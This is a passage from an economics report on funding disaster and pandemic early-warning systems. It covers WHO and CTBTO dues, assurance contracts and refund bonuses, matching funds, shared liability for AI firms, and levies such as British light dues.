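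None of these totals shows how much the cuts have affected surveillance. If WHO had spread the cut evenly, its surveillance work would have about a fifth less money than planned for 2026–27. WHO may have protected this work, since the health regulations require countries to report outbreaks to it. But WHO cannot easily move money that a donor has earmarked for something else, so the cuts may fall hardest on work that no donor has chosen to support.

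The United States can still read the outbreak notices that WHO publishes, so outside emergencies it can benefit from other countries' dues without paying any. But it has given up its vote and its part in WHO's private exchanges with governments, and that loss may matter in an emergency.

### The nuclear test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), based in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor for nuclear explosions. The stations that record ground vibrations and ocean sound also pick up earthquakes, so the CTBTO sends their data to tsunami warning centres, a practice it began after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

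Using stations built to monitor an arms control treaty is a cheap way to support tsunami warning, because governments have already paid for them. It also makes the warning centres depend on decisions about arms control. A dispute over the treaty could close a station that forecasters find useful, and their needs would probably have little influence on the decision.

Many countries do not pay on time. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that by the end of 2025, 104 of the treaty's 187 signatories had paid that year's dues in full, 20 had paid in part, and 63 had paid nothing. The 23 August 2026 edition lists 95 states that had paid their 2026 dues in full.

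That is 56 per cent of states for 2025, but the CTBTO had probably collected a much higher share of the money. Most of the 63 states owed very little, while China, Japan, Germany, Britain and France had paid in full. So had Russia, although it withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023. The most important exception is the United States, which had paid only part of its dues. It is responsible for more than a fifth of the total, so the amount it still owed could matter more than the debts of all 63 combined.

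In 2007 the United States owed the CTBTO $38 million, roughly a year and a half of its dues, and lost its vote, according to The Washington Times (2007). The organization, whose yearly budget was then about $100 million, warned that it could not complete its network without the American money, and officials worried that other countries would start withholding theirs.

Some American critics think the United States pays too much. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that the US defence department spends millions of dollars a year maintaining American stations in the network, while US dues help to maintain stations elsewhere. It proposes that the CTBTO pay most of the cost of the American stations too. The complaint is reasonable as far as dues are concerned, because the formula doesn't count what a country spends directly. But the United States wants to detect foreign nuclear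 tests for its own reasons, so it may benefit more from the network than its income-based share reflects.

In late 2025 the members froze the budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, according to CTBTO (2026). If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the same money will buy nearly 6 per cent less after two years. Stations will still wear out at the same rate, so the CTBTO will have to find savings elsewhere or put off repairs.

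### Why dues do not end free riding

In theory, dues can raise spending to the efficient level, but only if each country's share of the cost matches its share of the benefit. In the ten-country square-root example, splitting every dollar equally among the countries raised spending from $20 million a year to the efficient $2 billion.

If one of the ten countries has to pay 20 per cent because it is richer, but gains no more from warnings than the others, it would want a budget of $500 million, because each dollar beyond that would bring it less than 20 cents of benefit. A country paying 5 per cent would want $8 billion. Members of international bodies usually try to agree on budgets by consensus, which gives the country that wants the least a strong position. If the country paying 20 per cent held out, the budget would be $500 million. That is still twenty-five times what the countries would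 spend separately, but only a quarter of the efficient level.

A majority vote would solve that problem but could lead the country to leave. At a budget of $2 billion, the country would pay $400 million and get $400 million of benefit, so it would gain nothing by belonging.

Dues fix how much each member pays but don't stop members from leaving, which is tempting even when the shares are fair. If ten countries split a $2 billion annual budget equally, each pays $200 million and gets $400 million of benefit. If one leaves and the other nine keep paying the same amount, spending falls only to $1.8 billion. The country that left still gets about $380 million of benefit and pays nothing, so it is $180 million a year better off. Each of the others is about $20 million worse off and has the same reason to leave.

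Most governments stay in WHO and the CTBTO and pay most of what they owe. For a small country, the dues are a minor expense, and quitting could damage its reputation or its relations with larger members. A country has less reason to stay if it pays a fifth of the budget and can get much of what it wants by dealing with other governments directly.

A body can discourage members from leaving by reserving some benefits for them. The CTBTO, for example, gives full access to its data only to countries that have signed the treaty, and governments value that data for watching their rivals. An early-warning system has less room to do this. It can reserve votes, training and contracts for members, but if it also withholds warnings, people who could have been saved at almost no extra cost will die.

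## Ways to raise money without compulsion

A country can stop paying its dues and still get most of the benefit. A conditional pledge makes staying out riskier, because nobody pays unless enough countries join. Sponsors can also reward payment with matching money, and operators can reward it with private services or data. Liability instead gives firms a financial reason to watch for danger themselves.

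### Pledges that bind only if others join

An assurance contract is a pledge that the organiser collects only if total pledges reach a stated target. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a river. A resident who expects the neighbours to stay at home won't waste effort on a dike that will be too low, and one who expects them to build it would rather let them do the work.

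The mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort by starting work only if enough people turn up. To stop people leaving the work to others, the mayor has to start only if everyone agrees to help, because then anyone who refuses gets no dike.

Even that contract can fail. If two people refuse, neither can get the dike funded by agreeing alone, so both may keep refusing. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million stable outcomes for a town of 25 people, and the town gets its dike in only one of them.

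His solution, the dominant assurance contract, adds a bonus. If the target is missed, the organiser pays everyone who signed, and they owe nothing. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of an $80 pledge towards something worth $100 to the person pledging. Signing brings a gain of $20 if everyone else signs, and the bonus if someone else refuses. Refusing brings nothing in either case. Signing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the others do.

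This contract suits the earlier example of a $2 billion system worth $1.125 billion to one large country and $45 million to each of 20 small ones. That system cannot go ahead if any of the 21 drops out. Suppose the large country pledges $1.12 billion and each small one pledges $44 million, for a total of $2 billion. If all 21 sign, the large country gains $5 million and each small one gains $1 million.

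Now suppose a foundation promises that if the contract fails, it will pay $500,000 to every country that signed. A small country that signs gets either $1 million of net benefit or the $500,000, and one that refuses gets nothing. If the governments behave as the model predicts, the foundation pays nothing. The most it could pay is $10 million, if 20 countries signed and one refused.

However, the countries value the system at only $25 million more than its price, so a cost overrun of 1.3 per cent would make the deal impossible. The organiser also has to know what the system is worth to each government. A small country that privately valued it at $43 million would lose $1 million if the contract succeeded, so it might refuse, and the deal would fail.

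Governments have a reason to understate these values, since a country that claims to care little may get a smaller bill. Samuelson concluded from this that no decentralised pricing system could set the best level of a public good. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok calls refund bonuses a challenge to that conclusion. His more modest 1998 paper sets aside the problem of finding out what people want and deals only with getting them to pay.

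Tabarrok assumes that the organiser can enforce the contract, but a government's pledge may depend on a later vote in parliament. Governments may also be slow to sign, as the United States was with part of its pledge to the Pandemic Fund. Organisers could ask governments to deposit the money in advance and refund them if the target is missed, but fewer governments might then take part.

### When there are more possible payers than the contract needs

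In the earlier example, any 20 of the 75 small countries could join the large one. If all 75 may sign, no single small country is essential, so each has much less reason to pledge.

Whether a small country should sign depends on how many other small countries it expects to sign. If exactly 19 do, its own pledge completes the deal and gains it $1 million. If 20 or more do, it would get the system without signing, and signing costs it $44 million. Leaving the bonus aside, it should sign only if the first case is more than 44 times as likely as the second. The second case was impossible when only 20 small countries were eligible, because at most 19 others could sign.

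A larger bonus could make up for this, but it would be expensive. Suppose a country sees a 10 per cent chance that exactly 19 others will sign, a 10 per cent chance that more will, and an 80 per cent chance that the contract will fail. It would need a bonus of about $5.4 million to make signing worthwhile. If the contract failed with 19 small countries signed up, their bonuses alone would cost the sponsor over $100 million.

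Tabarrok shows that any group of exactly the required size is stable once formed. But there are about 800 million billion ways to choose 20 countries from 75, and each country prefers the groups that don't include it.

The organiser could invite only 20 named countries, which would make every pledge essential again. The other 55 would still benefit without paying, and the named countries might reasonably ask why they were chosen. A named country might also refuse in the hope that the organiser would invite a replacement. Countries have to believe that the organiser would abandon the system if one of them refused, and that is hard to believe when 55 others could be asked to pay instead.

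The problem gets worse when nobody knows how much the others value the system. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* works through a case in which the system's value to each person is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1. The organiser does best by requiring about half the group to sign. With 100 people, the contract raises about $2 on average, after bonuses, towards a system worth $50 to the group. With 400 people, it raises only about $4, although the total value is $200.

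The money grows only with the square root of the number of people because each person's signature is less likely to decide the outcome in a larger group. The chance that exactly the required number of people sign is about 8 per cent with 100 people and 4 per cent with 400. Tabarrok claims that the money grows in proportion to the number of people, but this seems to be a slip, because his own formula gives the square root.

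This matters less for governments than for a public appeal, because there are fewer than 200 of them. It also matters less if the organiser knows the minimum value that everyone places on the good. If that minimum is $1, the organiser can charge each participant just under $1, on condition that everyone signs.

Laboratory tests of the bonus are encouraging. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten people two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each person privately learned what the project was worth to them, which was between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. Adding a 20 per cent bonus to refunds of pledges made in the first minute raised the success rate by more than half compared with ordinary refunds, and the value of the extra successes covered the bonuses paid when projects failed.

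Bonuses on all pledges worked about as well but cost more, because people rushed to pledge at the end and sometimes narrowly missed the target. A 10 per cent bonus was less effective than a 20 per cent one. In another experiment, Cason and Zubrickas found that bonuses also help when people can support several projects, as governments can with warning systems.

The total value of these projects to the group was always at least 56 per cent above their cost, compared with about 1 per cent for the 21-country system. The experiments are good evidence that a bonus helps people coordinate on a clearly worthwhile project, but not that it would secure funding for one whose value barely exceeds its cost.

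### Groups that had to reach a target

Other experiments have tested whether groups can reach a target without a bonus. Participants paid to prevent a shared loss that represented dangerous climate change. Like contributors to a warning system, they had to decide whether to pay towards a total that the group might not reach if others paid too little.

In an experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2008), groups of six played for real money. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds, without talking to the others. If the group paid in at least €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. Each player would keep €20 if everyone paid €2 every round, but only €4 on average if nobody paid. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

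In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), Scott Barrett, who also sorted global public goods by how much cooperation they need, blames the failures mainly on the ban on communication. He argues that a treaty would solve the problem easily. Under the treaty, each of the six players would pay €20 and keep €20. If one left, the other five could cut their payments to €16.80 each, or €84 in total. The player who left would then have to pay the remaining €36 of the €120 needed to avoid the loss, and would keep only €4.

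This kind of coordination works because everyone knows the target. Barrett's main result is that uncertainty about the target normally prevents it, while uncertainty about the size of the loss makes little difference.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the effect in 2014 with groups of ten. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the design. Each player had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that was at risk. Players could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip earned each player €0.05. If the group contributed too few, each player lost €15. Players could announce their plans beforehand but did not have to keep to them.

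The target was either 150 chips or a random number in a range centred on 150. Ten groups played each version. A group needed some of the €1 chips to reach 150, so the table also shows what one more chip was worth to the player who bought it.

| Target | Approximate value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
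| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

When the target is known, the chip that reaches it saves its buyer €15. When the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip cuts the chance of the loss by only about 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip earns. The chip costs €1, so a selfish player won't buy it, although it is worth about €2 to the group. Uncertainty about the target therefore makes a threshold good much like a summation good, with the usual incentive to free ride.

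Among the versions with an uncertain target, one more chip was worth its price only in the one with the narrowest range, which was also the only one where any group succeeded. Even there, it was worth buying only if the other players had brought the total close to 145, so they still had to trust one another. Hurlstone and colleagues also calculated each group's chance of success across all possible targets. Across this experiment and one that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2012, the average chance was 85 per cent with a known target and about zero with the widest range.

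Hurlstone and colleagues then ran a longer game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and chose to pay $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group missed its target, its members lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that knew only the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it.

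| What the group knew about the target | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. It probably also made success more likely, but with ten groups in each row that difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups that got the precise warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, though this was just $2 more per player than an equal share of $120.

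Announcements were also less reliable under uncertainty. When the range was wide, players promised less than they thought the group needed, then paid less than they had promised. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a known target in which announcements helped groups of rich and poor players, because the rich could show they were willing to pay more. Another experiment found that an intermediate target halfway through made success slightly more likely.

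The organiser of a warning system has an advantage over climate negotiators because it can set a firm price, for instance by getting a fixed-price contract before asking for pledges. Suppose the $2 billion system might instead cost anything from $1.9 billion to $2.1 billion. An extra $1 million from a small country then raises the chance of completing it by half a percentage point, which is worth only $225,000 to that country. The extra million would be worth paying only if the range were narrower than $45 million, or about 2 per cent of the price. The large country would gain more from covering an overrun, but it has already pledged almost everything the system is worth to it.

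The experiments used small sums, and most of the players were probably students. A finance ministry might do better than they did because it can negotiate for months and has a reputation to protect. But it also has to persuade a parliament to pay, which is a good reason to expect it to do worse.

### Matching gifts

A sponsor can offer to match what governments give, so each dollar a government pays buys more. The table shows the effect of different matching rates in the ten-country square-root example, where the efficient level is $2 billion a year. Figures are in millions of dollars a year.

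| Match for each dollar given | Countries give | Sponsor gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| $1 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| $2.70 | 74 | 200 | 274 |
| $9 | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

A plain gift of $200 million would crowd out the countries' payments completely, but offering the same $200 million as a match raises their payments from $20 million to $74 million. The increase depends on the benefit curve. In the logarithmic example, the countries would give $20 million at any matching rate, which is still better than a plain gift replacing their payments.

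A fixed matching rate works best if the sponsor knows how widely the benefits spread. A rate of $9 is right for ten equal beneficiaries but too high for two. Quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl described in 2019, sets the match according to how many people give as well as how much. *Two Novel Mechanisms for Funding and Discovering Public Goods*, a set of notes on a 2021 talk by Tabarrok, covers it alongside refund bonuses. If country i gives cᵢ, the system receives

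G = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the sponsor pays the difference between G and what the countries gave. A single gift of $100 million gets no match, because squaring its square root gives $100 million again. Ten gifts of $10 million produce $1 billion, of which the sponsor pays $900 million.

The formula leads to the efficient level if each country considers only its own benefit. An extra dollar from country i raises G by the sum of all the square roots divided by √cᵢ. The country keeps giving until that increase is worth exactly a dollar to it, so at that point

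MBᵢ = √cᵢ / (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)

These fractions add up to 1 across all countries, which is Samuelson's condition. In the square-root example, each country gives $20 million and the system gets its $2 billion.

The sponsor has to supply $1.8 billion of that, or 90 per cent. With n equal countries, its share is always (n − 1)/n, so it rises as more countries share the benefits. A sponsor with that much money could nearly pay for the whole system alone. Governments could fill the matching pool through dues, but that would make payment compulsory again. If the pool is too small, the sponsor has to scale down the matches, and the total falls below the efficient level. For example, a pool of $200 million would produce only the $274 million in the table.

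Collusion can also break the formula. A single gift of $100 million would get no match, but a country could split it among ten of its agencies, $10 million each, and bring the total with matching to $1 billion. A rule of one gift per government would stop this, and governments are much harder to fake than accounts on a website. But the country could still give $10 million itself and quietly hand nine allies $10 million each to give in their own names. This would be most tempting if its own companies expected to get the contracts.

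### Selling a private service with the warning

A company may pay for public warnings because they make something else it sells more valuable. *National Early Warning System* (Samarajiva, Knight-John and colleagues, 2005), a paper for the think tank LIRNEasia, considered this option for Sri Lanka after the 2004 tsunami. It preferred a government-led system but suggested that, if this proved too difficult, private companies could supply warnings bundled with their own products.

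Hotels were one candidate because they could warn guests, staff and immediate neighbours, and recover the cost through room prices. Beach hotels would watch for cyclones and tsunamis, while inland hotels would watch for floods and landslides. But a fishing village far from any hotel might get no warning.

Insurers were the other main candidate, because a warning that saves lives and movable property also reduces claims. In the discussion published with LIRNEasia's *COLLOQUIUM April 1, 2005* (2005), one participant suggested that insurers would be happy to pay if about half of Sri Lankans had life insurance, instead of the 9 per cent who had it then. He imagined policies worth 100,000 rupees, or about $1,000.

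Insurers would save little on average from tsunami warnings. Samarajiva and colleagues put the death toll in Sri Lanka at 40,000. If a warning had saved half of those people and 9 per cent of them had such policies, insurers would have avoided 180 million rupees in claims. If a tsunami like that comes once every 500 years, the average saving is only 360,000 rupees a year, or about $3,600. Even with half the population insured, it would be about $20,000. Including property insurance and more frequent dangers such as floods would strengthen the case for insurers to contribute, but they would still count only their customers' losses.

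If insurers provided the warnings, uninsured people would hear them without paying. Samarajiva and colleagues thought insurers might hesitate to make a small insured minority pay to protect the whole country. They also worried that insurers would warn too often, because an insurer saves on claims while other people bear the cost of a needless evacuation. They expected the problem to correct itself once people stopped responding to false alarms, but by then people might ignore a real warning too.

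Bundling works better for delivering warnings than for detecting danger, since a phone company already has a network that its customers pay for. GSMA's *DEWN* (2015) describes how Sri Lanka came to use the mobile operator Dialog's network for public alerts. The country's disaster agency used the system in May 2017 to warn of floods and landslides, according to ESCAP's *Asia-Pacific E-Resilience Toolkit Tool*. The government still had to find out about the danger and decide what to tell people.

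Selling everyday forecasts is a more promising way to help fund detection. Hallegatte estimates that most of the value of better weather services comes from everyday use. *Customised weather climate information packages* (Premarathne, 2024) proposes a public–private business that would provide Sri Lankan farmers with local forecasts. Farmers' payments could help maintain stations that also detect floods, provided the operator kept emergency alerts free. Disease laboratories might similarly sell routine tests, but asteroid surveys have few everyday customers.

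### Exchanging data only with those who share

Countries can also encourage each other to fund monitoring stations by sharing data only with countries that run one. Suppose a station costs $3 million a year to run, and its data are worth $1 million a year to each of ten countries, including its owner. No country will run a station just for its own use. But if all ten run one and share the data, each gets $10 million of data a year for $3 million.

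The exchange can sustain itself only above a minimum size. A country that joins two others gets data worth $3 million and just breaks even, and with fewer partners it loses money. An assurance contract could help by committing each country to build its station only if, say, four others do too.

This arrangement hurts countries that can't afford a station. If two of the ten are too poor to join, the other eight each gain $5 million a year after costs. The two outsiders each go without data worth $8 million a year, although sending it to them would cost almost nothing. Their combined loss of $16 million a year would pay for more than five stations.

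Excluding a poor country may also hurt the members. The next outbreak may start there, or it may be the best site for a tide gauge, so excluding it leaves a gap in everyone's coverage. Members could admit it for free, but richer countries might then also claim that they could not afford to pay. It would be better for members to pay for the country's station. Two stations would cost the eight members $6 million a year and provide extra data worth $16 million a year to them.

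Members can withhold raw measurements and research data from non-members without putting anyone in immediate danger, but withholding an urgent warning could. A government that expects to be warned anyway has less reason to join, so reciprocity can fund routine data exchange more easily than alerts.

### Making firms liable for one another

Firms whose products could cause a catastrophe may know about the danger before any government does. But a firm has little reason to watch its rivals if it loses nothing when one of them causes a disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes to change this for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems.

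Under his proposal, if one of these companies caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The idea comes from American insurance guaranty associations, through which other insurers cover claims when one becomes insolvent.

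A law would have to impose this liability, so the arrangement is not fully voluntary. But the companies would decide how much to spend on watching one another, whereas a compulsory fund for assessing AI systems would set the amount for them.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of damage and the responsible company could pay only $200 billion. The other companies would owe the remaining $800 billion. Suppose also that a programme for the companies to monitor one another's safety costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A company with a quarter of the shared liability would save an average of $200 million a year, so it would fund the whole programme by itself if necessary. If the largest share were a tenth, that company would save only $80 million a year and would not. The companies together would still save $800 million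 a year, so they would have good reason to split the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

Friedman expects companies to respond with safety agreements, outside audits and shared tools for controlling AI systems. The companies might also set up a mutual insurance scheme that charges riskier members more, as large American law firms have done. Competition law could discourage some of this cooperation, so he suggests an explicit exemption.

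The main objection is moral hazard, meaning that a company may take more risk if it expects its rivals to pay for part of the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company pay everything it can before the others pay anything, so that it has as much to lose as it does now.

He admits that this could bankrupt a company whose safety work other people need. The other companies could instead start paying once the damage reaches a fixed level, but that would weaken the responsible company's incentive to be careful. To limit this effect, he suggests treating the money as a loan that the responsible company must repay, and charging safer companies a smaller share.

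The smaller share would reward careful developers only if the formula measured care. Computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure a company's size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Audit results would measure care better, but the formula would then depend on someone doing the audits.

Friedman also points out that moral hazard already exists, because a company cannot lose more than it has and the public bears the remaining damage. His scheme would move that cost to rivals, who know the technology and have a reason to object to recklessness. This is a good reply if rivals can see what a company is doing and put pressure on it. But AI developers guard their secrets closely, so rivals might have to pay for a disaster they had no real chance to prevent.

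The scheme also depends on courts holding companies liable and on the industry being able to pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If the whole industry could pay at most $2 trillion, the companies would lose no more from a catastrophe on that scale than from a $2 trillion one, so they would have no extra financial reason to watch for the larger one.

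## How existing levies pay for warnings

A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, its users or a transaction, with the proceeds reserved for a stated purpose. Unlike a voluntary scheme, it does not have to make paying worthwhile for each payer. A levy on ships already funds the lighthouses around Britain and Ireland. Makers of flu vaccines, tests and drugs pay one towards pandemic preparedness, and large American financial companies pay one for a government office that looks for threats to the financial system.

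These three levies are imperfect models for a catastrophe warning system, since lighthouses mostly warn of fixed hazards such as rocks, and a financial crisis rarely kills anyone directly. But each has raised money for more than a decade, so they give some evidence of what a levy can and can't secure.

### What compulsion changes

Suppose 1,000 ships pass a reef each year. A light on the reef would cost £100,000 a year and be worth £1,000 to each ship, or ten times its cost in total. If payment is voluntary, each shipowner would rather let the others pay. A compulsory toll of £100 per ship covers the cost, and an owner can avoid it only by giving up the voyage, which makes sense only if the voyage was worth less than £100. Every ship that sails is £900 better off than it would be without the light.

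A compulsory levy can also make people pay for something that is worth less to them than it costs, which they would rarely choose to do. Suppose a second light would cost another £100,000 and be worth only £50 to each ship. The operator could double the toll to £200 and build it, leaving shipowners £50,000 a year worse off in total. They might not protest much, because paying £200 for two lights is still far better than having none.

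People pay the levy whatever they think of the service, so it doesn't measure their combined benefit. Samuelson's condition still gives the right amount to collect, but it depends on that benefit. Someone therefore has to decide how much to collect.

After choosing the amount, the government has to choose what to charge. The rate is

rate = R / (B × s)

where R is the revenue it wants, B is the base (whatever it charges for, such as tons of shipping or airline tickets), and s is the share of the base that the collector manages to reach.

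Each year, world output is roughly $120 trillion and airlines carry about 5 billion passengers. The table shows the levy rates that would be needed, if everyone paid, to fund the $2 billion system in the worked example and to close the $10.5 billion gap in preparedness funding that the World Bank and WHO estimated.

| Revenue each year | Share of world output | Same rate in dollars | Charge per air passenger |
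|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.0017% | $1 in every $60,000 | $0.40 |
| $10.5 billion | 0.0088% | $1 in every $11,400 | $2.10 |

The airline figure counts journeys, not people, so someone who flies out and back would pay at least twice. If the levy applied to only a quarter of passengers, the charge for the $2 billion system would rise from 40 cents to $1.60.

A charge this small would hardly affect travel. If the average fare is $200, 40 cents adds 0.2 per cent. Even if passenger numbers fell by the same percentage, airlines would lose 10 million of their 5 billion passengers, and the levy would raise $4 million less.

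Different people would pay under the two levies. The United States, which has about a quarter of the world's economy, would pay about $500 million under the levy on output. People who never fly would pay nothing under the levy on flights, although a pandemic threatens them too.

Affordability is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to a levy. The bigger problem is that no authority can tax the whole world's output or every airline passenger. Existing levies are narrower and rely on something the payer needs, such as access to a port.

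### Light dues

A merchant ship that ends a voyage at a British port owes light dues. *The Merchant Shipping (Light Dues) Regulations 2025* (2025) set the rate at 45p per ton of net tonnage, which measures the space a ship has for cargo and passengers. The minimum payment is £60 and the maximum is £22,500, so a ship of 100,000 tons pays the same as one of 50,000. Each payment covers a month, and a ship pays at most nine times a year.

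These limits greatly reduce the average charge per call for ships that call often. A 10,000-ton ferry that called 300 times a year would pay £4,500 per charge and £40,500 for the year, an average of £135 a call. Tugs, fishing boats and yachts that owe dues pay by the year or month instead, and many small vessels are exempt.

Trinity House, the lighthouse authority for England and Wales, collects light dues from ships at British and Irish ports (Trinity House, *Light Dues*). The money goes into the General Lighthouse Fund, which the UK's Department for Transport oversees. The fund pays Trinity House and its counterparts for Scotland and Ireland to maintain lighthouses, buoys and beacons.

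In the year to March 2025, the dues raised £90.3 million in the UK and £6.3 million in Ireland, according to the General Lighthouse Fund (2026). The Irish government added £6.8 million to cover the remaining cost of lights in the republic. Each penny on the UK rate raises about £2 million a year.

Shipowners have little chance of avoiding the dues. Under the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995*, the owner, the master and any agent who has paid the ship's other port charges are all liable. Harbour and customs authorities must report ships' arrivals and departures to the collector on request, so an owner can't easily hide a voyage. If the dues aren't paid, the collector can board the ship, seize cargo or equipment, and sell them at auction after five days. That power does not apply in Scotland, where the dues can still be recovered as a debt. A port can also detain the ship until someone produces a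 receipt, and for a large ship a few days' delay would probably cost more than the dues.

The income is fairly stable, partly because ministers can change the rate. By the end of 2021–22, the pandemic had reduced the tonnage subject to dues by 9.5 per cent, and three years later it was still 4.2 per cent below its pre-pandemic level. Ministers raised the rate in 2021 for the first time in eight years, then twice more. By 2024–25 the rate was 20 per cent higher than before the pandemic, and the fund's gross income was 14 per cent higher.

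The fund also keeps a reserve, which held around £60 million in 2025, partly to help pay for new ships. Ministers have set the reserve's minimum at £20 million, enough for about three months. The General Lighthouse Fund expects the UK rate to reach 55p within ten years. In *Updating light dues payment rates*, the transport minister Keir Mather (2026) announced the first increases, to 46p for 2026–27 and 47p for the following year.

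Regular income seems to have helped with maintenance. In the latest figures, all three authorities kept their most important lights working 99.9 per cent of the time, whereas Indonesia's tsunami buoys had all been out of action for years by 2018. Lighthouses are easier to reach than deep-ocean buoys, so the levy doesn't explain the whole difference. In areas where the authorities aim to have a vessel within 12 hours of a new hazard, such as a wreck, however, they had one available 84 per cent of the time, missing their target of 90 per cent.

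Light dues are compulsory only for ships that end a voyage at a British or Irish port, where someone can make them pay. A ship that sails from New York to Rotterdam through the English Channel can free ride, using the British lights without paying. Mather was therefore only partly right when he told Parliament that the dues mean those who benefit from the lights pay for them directly.

### The argument over private lighthouses

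Economists long used the lighthouse as their standard example of a public good. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that nobody would build one for private gain unless the state rewarded the builder from a compulsory levy, because the builder could not make ships at sea pay. Samuelson later added that even an operator who could charge every passing ship shouldn't necessarily do so. Serving one more ship costs nothing, so when a toll keeps a ship away, the ship loses the benefit of the light and the lighthouse saves no money.

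*The Lighthouse in Economics* (Coase, 1974) challenged this tradition with the history of English lighthouses. Trinity House built none between 1610 and 1675, while private individuals built at least ten. In 1614, some 300 shipmasters, owners and fishermen asked Trinity House for lights at Winterton, in Norfolk. It seems to have done nothing, and private investors soon stepped in.

A private builder first collected signatures from shipowners and shippers who said they would benefit from a light and were willing to pay for it. He then asked the Crown for a patent that would allow him to build the lighthouse and charge ships presumed to have used it. Agents in the ports, often customs officials, worked out which lights each ship had passed and charged according to the ship's size. Coase used this history to argue that private enterprise could provide lighthouses. According to *Lighthouses*,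 a later survey of the debate, his article was so influential that the lighthouse became a symbol of the private sector's ability to supply public goods.

Critics replied that the state had made the tolls possible. The patents gave builders a legal right to charge, and a shipowner who hadn't signed the petition still had to pay. Andrew Odlyzko, quoted on Econlib, objects to a commentary that credited Coase with showing that shipowners had agreed to "voluntary tolls". He grants that Coase never used the phrase, but calls Coase's language ambiguous and his paper deeply flawed.

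In *Lessons of the Lighthouse*, Van Zandt (1993) concluded that no clear line separates private from government provision. The state can be useful even when a private owner builds and runs the light. Once ships rely on a light, its owner may be tempted to charge them more, and shipowners who expect this will be less willing to support the light. *Lessons of the Lighthouse* argues that a legal schedule of charges, with penalties for breaking it, can solve this problem.

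Geloso (2018) defends the market differently in *The lightship in economics*, arguing that government failure kept a proper market for coastal lights from emerging. Coase's history gives this some support. Trinity House opposed private lighthouses but was reluctant to pay for lighthouses itself, and it later obtained patents and leased them to private builders. Builders also needed patents to avoid infringing Trinity House's legal authority, so seeking them doesn't prove that builders needed compulsory tolls.

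But it is hard to see how an open market would have made passing ships pay. Harbours might have included lights in their charges, since ships have to enter a harbour to unload. That works for lights near a harbour, which port charges usually fund even now, but it gives no harbour a reason to pay for a light on a distant reef that ships pass on their way to many ports.

The petitions make sense even if most of the signers would have preferred to free ride. A shipowner could reasonably want a toll that everyone had to pay and still refuse to give money to a voluntary fund. The patent achieved what an assurance contract is meant to achieve, without requiring everyone to agree. Signatures were easy to give, and Coase assumed that builders collected them the way people usually do for petitions, although he thought the signatures often reflected real support.

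Coase's evidence therefore supports having private companies build or run parts of a warning system, but it does little to show that they could raise the money without the state. In 1836 Parliament gave the public authorities the power to force the owners of the remaining private lighthouses to sell. Charges remained compulsory under public ownership.

The current limits on light dues also partly answer Samuelson's objection. Once a ship has paid for the month, or paid nine times in a year, another voyage adds nothing to its bill. The dues can still discourage a ship that calls only once, but the authorities have to raise the money somehow, and other taxes discourage useful activity too.

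### The Partnership Contribution

WHO's member states unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need to know which strains are spreading and get samples of them. They rely on the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network of laboratories that collects and studies viruses from around the world. Without the Framework, companies could profit from the network's work and leave governments to pay for it.

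Under the Framework, WHO asks companies that use the network to make a yearly payment, the Partnership Contribution. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* puts the total at $28 million a year, from makers of flu vaccines, diagnostic tests and drugs. WHO sends a questionnaire every year to find companies that should contribute. It collects the money itself and spends it on preparing countries for a flu pandemic, responding when one comes and paying the staff who run the scheme.

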